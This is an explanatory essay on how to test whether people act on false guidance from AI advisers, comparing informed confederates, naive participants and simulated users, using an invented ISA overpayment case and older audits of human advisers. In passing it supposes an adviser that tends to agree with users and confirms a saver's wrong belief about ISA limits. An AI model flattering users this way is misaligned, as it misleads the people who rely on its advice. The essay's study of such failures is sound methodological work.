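# Informed confederates and naive participants in tests of whether people act on an AI adviser's false guidance

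## What is being measured when an AI adviser's false guidance is acted on?

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person asks what to believe or do, such as a general chatbot, a bank's assistant or the AI summary above search results. Researchers and consumer groups can test an adviser with a sting, a covert test in which someone asks it a question, as an ordinary user would, to which the testers already know the answer. A sting shows whether the adviser gives false guidance. If the testers also track what the person does next, it can show uptake, which means acting on the guidance, as distinct from believing it, trusting the adviser or intending to act.

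The user in these tests can be an informed confederate or a naive participant. An informed confederate belongs to the test team, poses as a user and knows that the guidance is false. A naive participant receives the guidance without knowing that it is false or that anyone is studying false guidance. Both kinds of test report the percentage of people who "acted", but the percentages measure different things because only the confederates knew the guidance was false when they acted.

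### A sting, step by step

In an invented case, a saver in Britain has paid £14,000 into a cash ISA since April. An ISA is a savings or investment account on which the holder pays no tax. A person may pay in up to £20,000 in the 2026 to 2027 tax year, according to the government guidance page *Individual Savings Accounts*. The saver has another £8,000 and asks an AI adviser whether paying it into a stocks and shares ISA would exceed the allowance. It would, by £2,000, because the allowance covers all of a person's ISAs together, as the worked examples in *Individual Savings Accounts (ISAs)* show. The adviser replies, without hedging, that each account has its own £20,000 limit and the payment is fine.

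To turn this into a sting, the testers first write down the right answer and date it, because tax rules change. Someone then asks the question as a customer would, using a clean browser so that earlier chats don't affect the reply, and prepared facts to answer anything the adviser asks back. The testers keep the whole exchange, along with the version and settings of the system, and record whether the saver puts the £8,000 into the ISA. Finally, a grader marks the advice as right or wrong without knowing which adviser or experimental condition produced it, or what the saver did. Knowing that the saver overpaid can easily make the advice seem more misleading than it was.

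Researchers can do this kind of blind grading properly with modest resources. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 42 annotators judge 80 chatbot replies without telling them which recommendation each reply was meant to give, and required them to identify it correctly at least 85% of the time.

The closest published parallel to the ISA case is a test by Which?, a British consumer organisation. In September 2025 its researchers put 40 questions to six AI tools, including some with deliberate mistakes. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* gives an example, "how should I invest my £25k annual Isa allowance?" ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and advised on investing the full £25,000, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. The researchers kept text and video of each search, and Which? experts marked the answers against a set framework. The Which?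 press release, *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice*, also reports a separate survey in which 47% of people who search with AI said they trusted the results to a "great" or "reasonable" extent. Neither the test nor the survey tracked whether savers acted on the £25,000 advice.

A later Which? test of five tools on 15 money questions also did not measure whether anyone acted on the answers. Researchers scored the tools' accuracy at between 58% and 67%. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT gave different results in its own testing with search switched on, which is a fair reason for testers to record their settings.

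Auditors ran similar tests long before chatbots. In *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, McTigue (2014) told a US Senate committee about 19 visits to commercial tax preparers by investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. The investigators posed as a waitress with cash tips or a mechanic with side income. They had guidance on how to answer the preparers' questions, and the office compared each return with a correct one it had developed with tax experts. Two of the 19 preparers got the refund right, and the worst error overstated it by $3,718. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Most Tax Returns Prepared by a Limited Sample of Unenrolled Preparers* describes a similar exercise in 2008, in which auditors paid for 28 returns.

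A sting that also measures uptake combines parts like these. It is not yet standard practice for AI advisers, and few AI studies, if any, have run confederates and naive participants side by side. Some current audits have no human users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), a language model played vulnerable users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Researchers can learn a good deal about the chatbots' replies from that design, but not whether people would act on them.

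### Five outcomes

In the ISA case, a tester could record five different things and be tempted to label any of them "the user fell for it".

1. **False advice given.** The transcript contains the claim that each account has its own limit.
2. **Advice believed.** Asked how much more she may pay in this tax year, the saver answers £20,000, when the truth is £6,000.
3. **Adviser trusted.** She gives the adviser a high mark for reliability, which is an opinion about the adviser in general and may have little to do with this answer.
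4. **Intention to act.** She says that she will move the £8,000 tonight.
5. **Action taken.** The money arrives in the account.

Any of these can occur without the one after it. The saver may believe the advice but never make the transfer. She may also think poorly of chatbots and make the payment anyway because checking is a nuisance. Only the fifth outcome can count as uptake, and chat logs rarely show it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that these logs record what users say next but leave private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

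Studies usually measure trust as a stand-in for action because rating scales are easy to administer. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions generally separate the two, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. What people report can therefore differ from what they do. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026)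 were openly sceptical of AI's competence but relied on it heavily.

People's attitudes towards the topic under discussion are no more reliable a guide to whether they will act than their attitudes towards the adviser. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), talking with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but how much each kind of conversation shifted attitudes was uncorrelated with how much it increased signing.

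Stated intentions are closer to action, and official testing currently goes about that far. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot evaluation in which members of the public used chatbots to plan a meal or a trip, or to read about a television series without spoilers. The questionnaire afterwards had separate items for trust and for how likely people were to prepare the recommended meal or take the trip, but none for whether they cooked the meal. In its design document for the programme, NIST had hoped that large-scale field testing would reveal people's "subsequent actions and effects", so the omission seems to reflect the programme's stage of development more than a judgement that actions do not matter.

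Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, found that ratings and decisions diverged within a single experiment. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments. Each participant then talked with a chatbot that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance, and ranked the stocks again. For half the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to the person's job, income, household and values. For the other half, it used the same evidence in the same order without the personal details.

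Of the 120 people who got the tailored version, 71 (59.2%) changed their ranking, compared with 42 of the 120 (35.0%) who got the version without tailoring. Tailoring also roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's own ranking. Seven ratings of the chatbot, including correctness, intelligence, trustworthiness and willingness to come back, showed no detectable difference between the two groups, so those ratings alone would not have revealed the effect. However, participants who got the tailored version reported feeling more influenced.

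Measuring intentions instead can give a different result. Rahman and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to invest in each stock, on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation, the chatbot's favourite stock gained on its least favourite by 27.4 points without tailoring and by 27.6 points with it. Tailoring therefore made almost no difference to the likelihood ratings, although it did make a difference to the rankings.

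None of the experiment's rankings was wrong and no money changed hands, so it measured influence on a choice, not whether people acted on false guidance. With 120 people in each group, it could also have missed a small difference in ratings.

### Who would have done it anyway

A person who takes the wrong action after consulting the adviser might have taken it anyway. Some savers overpay into ISAs without consulting anybody, because they miscount or never knew the rule. The no-advice baseline is the share of comparable people who take the same wrong action without the adviser's guidance. Suppose 30 of 100 savers who consulted the adviser overpaid, as did 12 of 100 similar savers who consulted nobody. The adviser's guidance would then account for about 18 overpayments per 100 savers, and reporting 30% would overstate its effect.

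The Which? question shows how large the baseline can get. A person who sincerely asks how to invest a £25,000 allowance already has the rule wrong and might well overpay without an adviser. ChatGPT and Copilot failed to correct that error. In the invented ISA case, the saver is unsure and the adviser supplies the error. Both savers may overpay by the same amount, but the adviser did much more to cause the second overpayment.

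The "comparable" part of the definition is hard to satisfy. McTigue reported estimates from tax audits for 2006 to 2009 that 60% of returns from paid preparers contained errors, against 50% of the returns that people prepared themselves. McTigue warned against blaming the preparers for the ten-point difference, because people take their more complicated returns to preparers, and because an error on the form may have started with what the taxpayer told the preparer. People who choose to ask an AI adviser about ISAs probably differ in much the same way from those who do not. Randomly assigning people to advice or no advice deals with that problem.

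### What the person knows

A person in a sting may know that the advice is false, that nothing of their own depends on the choice, both, or neither.

| Person | Knows that the advice is false? | Knows that the situation is not real? | What "acting" amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed confederate | Yes | Yes | A performance |
| Participant in an imagined scenario | No | Yes | A choice with nothing riding on it |
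| Naive participant who believes the stakes are real | No | No | A real decision, inside limits that the testers set |
| Ordinary user | No | No, and it is real | A real decision with its full consequences |

Much recent research on AI advice puts people in imagined scenarios. NIST's instructions to its testers began "Suppose you want to". Park and colleagues asked their 121 participants which advisers they would let act for them in hypothetical tasks. Rahman and colleagues' investors did not know that the researchers had fixed the chatbot's ranking beforehand, but they knew they were not buying any shares. An adviser can deceive such people, just as it can deceive naive participants who think the stakes are real. But an imagined scenario cannot show whether people would choose the same way if the stakes were real.

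Experiments can have participants act with their own money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity after talking with either an AI or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked with the AI gave more, by 14.7% of the bonus. However, only £1 was at stake, while the saver in the ISA case is about to move £8,000.

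The naive participant knows as little as the ordinary user, but in a test the testers know what is coming and are responsible for it. This creates a dilemma, because the alternative is to use a confederate, whom the adviser cannot mislead. She knows that £20,000 is the limit for all her ISAs together, so when she "pays in" the £8,000 she is following a rule that somebody wrote before the conversation began. The tax investigators of 2014 were in the same position. They asked the preparers to let them file the returns themselves, and then never filed them. This did not weaken the audit, because its subject was the preparers, but it would have been a serious flaw if the question had been how many waitresses would sign and send a return that left out their tips.

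A naive saver can be misled, so her decision is evidence of whether people act on false guidance. It also means the testers cannot let her complete the payment, because they would be allowing someone to break the tax rules on advice they knew was wrong. They have to protect her, perhaps by using a mock account or their own money, or by stopping the transfer at the last moment, and explain the deception afterwards. If she notices that the account is fake, she is responding to an imagined scenario, and her payment no longer shows what she would do with her own £8,000.

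## What does an informed confederate's uptake figure mean?

An informed confederate "acts" by following a scripted decision rule, under which she counts as having acted if the adviser behaves in a specified way. In the ISA case, the rule might be "If the adviser states that the saver may pay in the £8,000, count the payment as made." The confederate figure is the share of confederate conversations in which she counts as having acted.

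Each transcript scores 1 if it meets the rule and 0 if it does not, and the confederate's uptake figure is the average score over all the conversations. Her beliefs and savings are not part of the calculation, so anyone could work out the figure from the transcripts alone. The testers need nothing more from her after the adviser's last reply, whereas they recruited the naive participant to decide after that reply whether to act on the advice.

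Once the testers have fixed the rule and the questions, the figure depends only on what the adviser said. It measures how often the adviser meets the rule and includes no observation of anyone being misled. The testers could run more conversations to estimate this rate more precisely, but they would learn nothing more about savers. If 80 of 100 independent conversations meet the rule, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 800 of 1,000 it falls to about 2.5.

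This assumes that the rule leaves the confederate no discretion. If she is told to act when the advice "seems convincing", she has to guess how someone who did not know the answer would respond, which is role-play and has its own problems.

### The parts of a rule

The trigger is the adviser behaviour that counts as grounds for acting. A permissive trigger is any false recommendation, including one that ends "but check with HMRC", the British tax authority. A stricter trigger requires the adviser to give the false recommendation without hedging. An even stricter one could require the adviser to repeat it after the confederate asks "are you sure?" Testers also have to decide what makes a recommendation false. If asked how to invest a £25,000 ISA allowance, an adviser could suggest a way to invest all of it without stating a false limit. That reply should probably count, because a saver who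 followed it would pay in more than the real limit.

The rule also has to fix what the confederate may say after her first question, so that a talkative tester doesn't help one tool more than another. In its test of five AI tools on money questions, Which? asked how much a person could borrow for a mortgage. The researchers had answers ready in case a tool prompted them for details: the user was employed, earned £35,000 and had saved £10,000 for a deposit. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity prompted for more information, including the salary and the deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews at first prompted only for the salary.

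A single extra line from a confederate can change the result. *Health Services as Credence Goods* (Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel, 2017) describes an audit in which students went to doctors in Chinese hospitals with identical flu-like complaints. The doctors prescribed antibiotics to 64% of them, but to only 39% of those who signalled that they knew about inappropriate antibiotic use. If some confederates in a sting volunteered what they knew and others kept quiet, the uptake figure would be an average of two different tests.

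The stopping point determines which of the adviser's replies counts. Suppose the adviser tells the saver in its first reply that each account has its own limit, then corrects this in its third. She counts as having acted on the false guidance if the script ends after the first reply, but not if it ends after the third. A stopping point can also protect the confederate. For *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, five healthy women trained for about two weeks to present the same asthma case to clinicians in rural China, and the researchers gave them standard phrases for refusing invasive procedures.

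The way testers count refusals can change which adviser ranks better. In a hypothetical comparison, one adviser answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, while another refuses 50 and gets 25 of the other 50 wrong. The first adviser's figure is 30%. The second's is 25% if refusals count as conversations in which the confederate did not act, but 50% if they are left out. Including refusals makes more sense when measuring uptake, because a person who gets no answer has no false advice to follow. Testers who include them should also publish the number of refusals, since an adviser could score 0% by refusing everything.

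Mixed answers are harder to classify. An adviser might give the correct combined limit in one sentence and approve the £8,000 payment in the next. Graders could go by the final recommendation, or count any reply that contains the false recommendation. Either rule is defensible if they choose it before reading the transcripts.

### One adviser, three figures

In this invented example, the uptake figure depends entirely on the trigger. Confederates hold 100 conversations with one adviser about the ISA payment. The adviser gives confident false advice in 50, hedged false advice in 30, and either correct advice or a refusal in the other 20. When the confederates ask "are you sure?", the adviser repeats its claim in 30 of the 50 conversations with confident false advice and backs down in the other 20.

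| Trigger for "acting" | Conversations that count | Confederate figure |
|---|---|---|
| Any false recommendation | 50 + 30 | 80% |
| An unhedged false recommendation | 50 | 50% |
| An unhedged false recommendation, repeated when challenged | 30 | 30% |

Using the same transcripts, the company that runs the adviser could announce that 30% of test users acted on false advice, and a campaigner could announce 80%. Testers can prevent this by choosing the trigger before the first conversation or by publishing all three figures. Publishing all three takes very little extra work if every confederate asks "are you sure?" only at the end, because graders can apply the first two triggers to what the adviser said before that question.

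The 80% is still useful as a measure of exposure. It is the share of conversations in which the adviser gave any false advice. If 100 naive savers received exactly the replies in these transcripts, false advice could cause at most 80 of them to overpay, because the other 20 would never receive any. The true number could be 75 or 5, and we can't tell from the transcripts.

Savers' uptake could exceed the figures that the stricter triggers give. Suppose 45 of the 50 savers who got confident false advice paid in the money, as did 15 of the 30 who got the hedged version. Uptake would then be 60%, above the 50% figure. If only 20 of the first group and 5 of the second paid in the money, uptake would be 25%, below all three figures.

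The 80% ceiling applies only to the confederates' conversations. Real savers may phrase their questions differently and get more false advice than the confederates did. The ceiling also covers only the uptake that false advice causes. Some savers who got correct advice or a refusal might overpay anyway, as people in the no-advice baseline do. If all 80 savers who got false advice overpaid and 5 of the other 20 did too, the naive figure would be 85%, but the false advice could have caused at most 80 of those 85 overpayments.

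### How older audits handled the action

Many audits of human advisers and sellers ended once the tester received a recommendation. In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained auditors met financial advisers and presented different investment portfolios. Some auditors appeared to be chasing funds with high past returns, a habit that suited the advisers' financial interests, while others held company stock or index funds with very low fees, which did not. The advisers failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced those that served the advisers' own interests. They pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

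Those findings concern what the advisers encouraged. *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), a brief on the same project by the behavioural research group ideas42, cites an estimate from earlier academic research that conflicts of interest in the investment industry cost Americans $17 billion a year. An audit of recommendations alone could not have produced that estimate, because the cost depends on what real clients went on to buy.

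A study of dentists by Gottschalk and colleagues similarly stopped before treatment. In 2016 they sent one man to 180 dentists in the canton of Zurich. He had a patch of decay limited to the enamel, and four reference dentists had independently agreed that it needed no treatment. He showed every dentist the same X-ray and asked for a cost estimate whenever one proposed treatment. Fifty of the 180 dentists (28%) recommended at least one filling. Their estimates averaged 535 Swiss francs, and together they proposed filling 13 different teeth. The man got a bill for the check-up, but he could not accept a filling because his teeth had to be in the same condition for the next dentist.

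The researchers had emailed more than 6,000 people to find a suitable tester, received 49 replies and chosen one man in his twenties. The 28% therefore rests on a good random sample of dentists but only one patient. Nobody would take it as an estimate of how many patients accept needless fillings. A confederate figure for an AI adviser has the same limitation, but the word "acted" makes readers more likely to mistake it for an estimate of how many people would follow the false advice.

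In other audits, the testers went through with the purchase. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) contrast their study with the dental study on this point, because their undercover customers took a broken computer to a repair shop and asked for an actual repair. *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, an earlier paper by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, tested whether insurance makes repairers less honest. According to Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016), the testers visited 61 Austrian shops with identical scripts and identical machines, each with a faulty memory module installed by the researchers, and half of them claimed to be insured. Repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*.

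*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013) reports an experiment in Athens in which researchers varied what taxi passengers appeared to know. Drivers took passengers who seemed ignorant of the best route on significantly longer detours, and passengers who seemed ignorant of the local tariff were about 15 percentage points more likely to get a manipulated bill. In a second experiment, reported in *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some passengers mention that their employer would reimburse the fare. Drivers overcharged these passengers or took them on detours more often.

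These testers spent real money, but the researchers had decided on the purchases in advance, so the payments can't be used to estimate how many customers would have agreed to them. This hardly matters for taxis and repairs. A passenger driven on a detour pays for it whatever she believes about the route, so the tester's bill is a fair guide to what an ordinary passenger in the same position would have paid. But an ISA saver loses nothing unless she follows the advice. An auditor can therefore measure the harm from a dishonest driver without observing a passenger's judgement, while the harm from an AI adviser that only talks depends on what the user decides.

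Medicine has the largest body of work of this kind. A standardised patient, or simulated patient, is a trained person who visits a clinician or pharmacist with a scripted complaint, usually unannounced, and records what happens. In *Simulated patient methodology for the investigation of community pharmacy practice*, Kunow and Langer (2025) found that studies of pharmacies alone had been done in at least 52 countries. The outcomes are the professional's actions. For *Medication Recommendation, Counseling, and Pricing for Nasal Sprays in German Community Pharmacies*, two master's students played the patients, and the researchers recorded which medicine the pharmacy staff recommended, what they asked and explained, and what the medicine cost.

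A standardised patient may leave with a prescription or a packet of pills, but she does not take them. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, standardised patients made 97 visits to clinics in rural China, presenting the symptoms of diabetes. Clinicians gave medication in 44 of the visits and, judging from the published percentages, 17 of those 44 included a drug that the researchers classed as harmful. The result is alarming as a measure of the clinicians, but it is an incomplete measure of patients because some real patients would have left the packet unopened and others would have taken every pill.

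The Which? tests of AI tools stopped at an earlier stage than any of these audits. Researchers marked each answer out of 20 on accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility, and added up the marks. Gemini scored highest overall, at 68%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 60%.

Nobody can calculate an uptake figure from these scores. Answers could earn partial marks, so an accuracy score of 58% does not mean that 42% of the answers were false. The errors also differed in how easily a person could act on them. ChatGPT's answer about the best savings rates included a product that does not exist, and a saver who tried to open the account would soon find out. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024, which a taxpayer could copy into a calculation without noticing the error. Google objected that 15 questions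 were not a representative sample, a reasonable point that would also apply to a confederate figure from the same questions.

### What the figure is good for

A confederate figure is most useful for comparing advisers, or versions of one adviser, under the same rule and script. The dental audit compared dentists this way. Every dentist saw the same man with the same X-ray, so differences in their recommendations could not come from differences in the teeth. On half of the visits he wore a good suit and an expensive watch, and on the other half cheap clothes and an old backpack. On some visits he also mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to an online dental advice site. When he did not mention it, he got significantly fewer recommendations for needless fillings in the suit than in the cheap clothes. Each extra day's wait for an appointment was also associated with a drop of more than one percentage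 point in the chance of a needless filling, which Gottschalk and colleagues took as a sign that dentists with time to spare recommend more work.

A company could use the same approach before and after updating its AI adviser, but it would need to report results for more than one trigger. Suppose an update to the adviser in the invented example turns 25 of the 50 confident errors into hedged ones. The uptake figure then falls from 50% to 25% under the unhedged trigger but stays at 80% under the permissive one. Whether the update protected anyone depends on how people respond to hedged advice, which a test with informed confederates cannot show.

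Confederates can also ask for advice that would be too dangerous to give to members of the public, such as whether to double the dose of a heart medicine. A chatbot that receives only text cannot examine anybody, so a healthy confederate can describe any symptom and come to no harm. The dental researchers did not have this advantage. They wanted a patient with real decay because a dentist would examine him, and they could not study dentists who do too little because that would have meant leaving him without necessary treatment.

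Consent is also simpler when a confederate questions an AI adviser, because there is no clinician to deceive and the only person in the conversation knows what is going on. For studies that send simulated patients to clinicians, *Comparing the use of direct observation, standardized patients and exit interviews*, a systematic review, describes the recommended practice as "in-principle consent", in which clinicians agree to a visit without knowing when it will happen. *Simulated patient methodology applied in health services research*, a scoping review, found uneven practice, with 32 reports stating that ethics approval was unnecessary and 20 lacking information about the approval process.

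### Where rules come from

Most rules start with expert judgement. In the dental audit, the Swiss treatment guidelines and the four reference dentists agreed that the tester needed no filling, and the researchers counted any recommendation that included a filling as overtreatment. Dentists are well placed to make that judgement. A rule for uptake also requires judging which bad advice people follow, and a dentist or tax expert may have no particular insight into that. Experts may even judge it badly, because an error that looks absurd to a specialist can look sensible to a customer.

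Testers could also base the trigger on American consumer-protection law, where the test is generally whether a claim is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. They would count the confederate as having acted whenever a reasonable consumer would have relied on the adviser's reply. The resulting figure would help a regulator decide whether a company should answer for its adviser's mistakes. It would be less useful for predicting what real consumers do, because they are sometimes careless and sometimes more suspicious than a reasonable consumer would be.

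Legal standards can also be too imprecise to apply as written. Investment brokers in the United States had a legal duty to give "suitable" advice, which ideas42 described as a vague guideline. Two testers could honestly apply that word to the same transcript and disagree. They would need more specific rules on, for example, whether a warning in the last line cancels a false recommendation in the first, and to write those rules they would again have to rely on their own judgement.

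Testers could instead base the rule on data about how often real users act on confident advice and on hedged advice. The confederate figure would then be a prediction about people, and its accuracy would depend on how closely those users resembled the people the testers wanted to know about.

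## Does a tester who knows the answer get the same advice as an ordinary user?

A figure obtained with confederates depends on the adviser's answers, which depend partly on what the confederates typed. Someone who knows which facts matter will usually include them, but someone who doesn't may leave them out without noticing.

In the ISA case, a confederate who knows the rule might write, "I've paid £14,000 into a cash ISA since April. Can I pay another £8,000 into a stocks and shares ISA?" The adviser has both amounts and only needs to add them up. An ordinary saver might ask, "Can I have a stocks and shares ISA as well as a cash one?" The correct answer is yes, but she could easily take that as permission to pay in the £8,000. She would then overpay even though the adviser had told her nothing false. Or she might ask, "Each ISA has its own limit, doesn't it?", and an adviser that tends to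 agree with users could confirm her mistake.

The two women would also react differently to the reply. The confederate would recognise a false limit and could immediately ask "are you sure?" The saver would have no reason to challenge an answer that sounds fine, so she would thank the adviser and move on.

These differences could raise or lower the rate of false advice. A complete question probably makes the adviser more accurate, but a tester who hopes to catch an error may word her question in a way that invites one, perhaps without meaning to. The conversation gap is the part of the difference between the confederate and naive figures that arises because the two groups get different advice.

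### What happened when ordinary people asked

The best evidence on how much the asker matters comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK imaginary medical problems and asked what they would do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from looking after yourself at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms.

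The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than theirs.

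Part of this loss happened before the participants decided anything. The researchers searched the conversations for relevant conditions and found that the models mentioned them much less often than when the models were given the full scenario.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
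| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

A confederate who types in everything on her fact sheet does much the same as the researchers did when they gave the models the full scenario, so her conversations would tend to show the adviser at its best. The drop from the middle column to the last is between 18 and 32 percentage points. Missing facts may not explain all of it, because the researchers asked the models directly for the relevant conditions, whereas participants could ask whatever they liked.

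Command R+ did worst with the full scenario and best with participants. The figures in the last column have margins of error of about six points either way, so the change in order could be due to chance. If it is real, using well-informed confederates to compare advisers could mislead testers, because the adviser that does best with complete questions may not do best with ordinary users.

To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or unprompted. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?",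 which narrowed what the model was likely to discuss.

Two participants had the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a life-threatening bleed around the brain). Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. We can't be certain the missing detail made the difference, because these models can give different answers to identical messages. But a doctor posing as the patient would have known that the sudden onset mattered, and would be unlikely to leave it out by accident.

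Participants sometimes improved the models' answers too. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain that a kidney stone causes, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first and the participant steered it to the right conclusion. A confederate's conversations therefore may not always contain less false advice than an ordinary user's.

Bean and colleagues' participants did not know the right answers, but they knew they weren't ill. They worked from a written description, which included irrelevant details about the patient's life so that they would have to pick out what mattered. A person with a real headache has no text to copy from, but she knows where it hurts without looking it up and has a stronger reason to keep asking. It is hard to say which of them would give an adviser better information.

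The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions when a user leaves something out, which would shrink the difference between the advice informed and uninformed askers get. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would do better with real users or just widen the gap between what the models can do alone and what people get from them. The study's percentages also measure how often a model mentioned something right, so they can't be converted into a rate of confident false advice. I would therefore use the mechanism from this experiment but not its numbers.

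### Simulated users

Many testers now replace the human asker with a simulated user, a language model prompted to play the user in a conversation with the adviser. This is much cheaper than recruiting people, and it gives some idea of what happens when a well-briefed, cooperative actor takes the user's place.

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the patient. They told it that it had no medical knowledge, should use everyday language and must not invent symptoms. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, doing better than people on both. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in either all ten trials or none.

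A simulation could still be useful if it was too optimistic by a constant amount, because testers could correct for that. The researchers checked whether the scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were also easy for people. In scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher on choosing a course of action, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher, and for two of the three models the margin of error included zero. For naming conditions, the estimated relationship was close to zero or slightly negative. Telling GPT-4o that it has no medical knowledge does not remove the knowledge, which may be why it passed on the symptoms that mattered.

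Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, made a larger comparison in customer service. They used 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard benchmark in which an AI agent must handle requests such as flight changes and returns while following company policy. The customer is normally simulated, but the researchers had 451 people play the customers, three to each task, and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

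The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with customers simulated by models. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models than with people, but lower with four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attributed the lower rates to those four models' difficulty in following complicated instructions, and did not take them as evidence that the models were more realistic.

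The simulated customers gave more information at the start, were more polite and pushed back less than people did. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode, and took eight messages to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, introduced itself in full sentences, volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number and finished in three.

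To measure the resemblance, the researchers built an index that averages six scores, each out of 100. Four of them cover behaviour: style of communication, how much information the customer gives and when, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. For each feature of behaviour, the researchers took the simulator's value *M* and the human value *H* and calculated

$$\frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100.$$

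The score is 100 if the two values are the same and falls as they become more different. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's contained a polite phrase, which gives a score of about 48. For messages of three words or fewer, the shares were 1.0% and 29.0%, which gives about 7. The researchers averaged these scores within each of the four kinds of behaviour.

The fifth score in the index measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent matched people's ratings. The sixth measures how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matched its success rate with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty, found the difference between the two success rates at each level, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. A smaller average difference gives a higher score.

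People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared one group with another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. That average includes a score of only 45.1 for communication style. For a sting, the separate scores are probably more informative than the average. If a tester wants to know whether an adviser gives false guidance about ISAs, it matters a lot whether the simulated saver volunteers the £14,000, and probably much less whether it says "please" too often.

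The people in this comparison were also acting, following written instructions about who they were and what they wanted. The researchers discarded conversations if an automated judge found that the person had played the part badly or filled in the survey carelessly. Some of the discarded people may have been impatient or vague, as real customers are. Those who remained might therefore have been more patient and clear than real customers, in which case the most that simulation can inflate success would be higher than 14.2 points.

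Human confederates, like simulated users, work from a script or a fact sheet, answer whatever the adviser asks, and lose nothing if the advice is bad. But a human confederate types like a person, gets bored, and learns from one conversation to the next, while a simulated user normally starts each conversation afresh. The testers also tell an informed confederate that the guidance is false, whereas a simulated user may have to rely on what it learned in training. So the 14.2 points can't be taken as an estimate of how much human confederates would distort a sting.

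### Older doubts about confederates

In psychology experiments on conversation, researchers often replace one speaker with a confederate, a member of the research team, so that every naive participant has the same partner. Kuhlen and Brennan (2012), in *Language in dialogue*, reviewed this practice and concluded that it works best when the confederate takes the initiative in speaking, or when the researchers want to study reactions to unusual behaviour. It is riskiest when the confederate is the listener and knows more than the task would justify, because each partner in a conversation influences the other.

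An experiment on storytelling shows how a listener's knowledge can spoil a result. In 1987, Brown and Dell had people retell stories and concluded that what the listener knew didn't affect whether speakers mentioned the instrument a character had used. But their listeners were confederates who had heard the same stories repeatedly. *Addressees' needs influence speakers' early syntactic choices* (2002) tested the idea again with naive listeners, some of whom could see a picture of the action and the instrument. Speakers were more likely to mention an unusual instrument, and to mention it early, when the listener had no picture. The earlier confederates may have hidden a real effect by behaving like people who already knew the story.

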